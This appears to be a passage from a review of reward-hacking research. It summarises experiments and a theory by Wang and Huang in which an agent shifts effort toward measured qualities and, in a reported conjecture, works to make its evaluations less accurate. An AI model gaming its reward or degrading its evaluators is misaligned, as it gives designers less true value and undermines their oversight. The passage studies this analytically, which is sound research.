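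Ulurmak and Kurban recommend changing one part of the training while keeping the base model, the data and the evaluation as constant as possible, and measuring the true goal separately from the proxy. Pan and colleagues came close to this by varying one kind of optimization power at a time, and Beigi and colleagues did so by changing the reward partway through training. Both found that more optimization of a flawed reward could cause more exploitation. But both used small systems and chose the flaws themselves, so their results cannot show how often the largest models will find unplanned flaws.

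### A model of effort and evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, offers a theory that might fill that gap. It adapts an economic model of employees whose bosses can measure only part of their work. In their version, an AI agent divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities that its designers value, and the evaluation covers only K of them.

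The third of the paper's five axioms, called effective optimization, is that the agent shifts effort toward what the evaluation rewards. Wang and Huang argue that anyone who rejects it must also conclude that alignment training has no effect. They further assume that the agent behaves as if it had found the best division of effort for a mixture of two goals, scoring well and doing what the designers want. The model therefore leaves out the difficulty of searching for that division. It describes what happens when optimization succeeds, but it can't be used to predict whether training will find a particular exploit.

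These assumptions imply that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the designers would like, and usually puts in less. Its work has less true value than the same effort could have produced.

For example, suppose designers care equally about whether a program works and whether people can read it, but test only whether it works. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and let the agent give equal weight to the evaluation and to the designers' goals. Functionality then counts twice as much to the agent as readability, so the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on functionality. With one unit of effort, the true value, which is the sum of the two qualities, is 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

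If the agent has four times as much effort to spend, it still divides that effort 80 to 20, and the true value doubles to 2.68. In this part of the theory, more resources never make the outcome worse. But the true value falls if training ties the agent more closely to the evaluation. For example, raising the evaluation's weight from 50 to 90 percent lowers the true value with one unit of effort from 1.34 to 1.09.

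Wang and Huang's second theorem relies on the fact that each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, from 45 pairs for 10 tools to 4,950 for 100. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers shrinks toward zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking must therefore keep getting worse, but this does not follow from their first theorem, which does not compare different levels of coverage. In the example above, the agent achieves about 95 percent of the best possible value when one quality in two is measured, and 99.5 percent when one in 100 is measured, because the evaluation then distorts so little of its effort.

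Wang and Huang present their claims about a capability threshold as conjectures. They suppose that evaluations become less accurate as agents become more capable, because more complex work is harder to judge, and that an agent can also put effort into making its work harder to judge. They conjecture that an agent below some level of capability makes no such effort, because ordinary work brings a better return, but that above this level ordinary work brings diminishing returns and weakening the evaluation becomes worthwhile. They also conjecture that, just above the threshold, a more capable agent may produce less true value than a weaker one.

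In a partial argument, they compare the benefit of weakening the evaluation with the benefit of more ordinary work and look for the point where the two are equal. They have not shown in general that the comparison reverses only once, and the result depends on how quickly effort can degrade an evaluation, which nobody has measured. The jumps that Pan and colleagues saw and the threshold that Beigi and colleagues reported do not test the conjecture, because those agents exploited fixed flaws in their rewards and did not make the evaluation less accurate.
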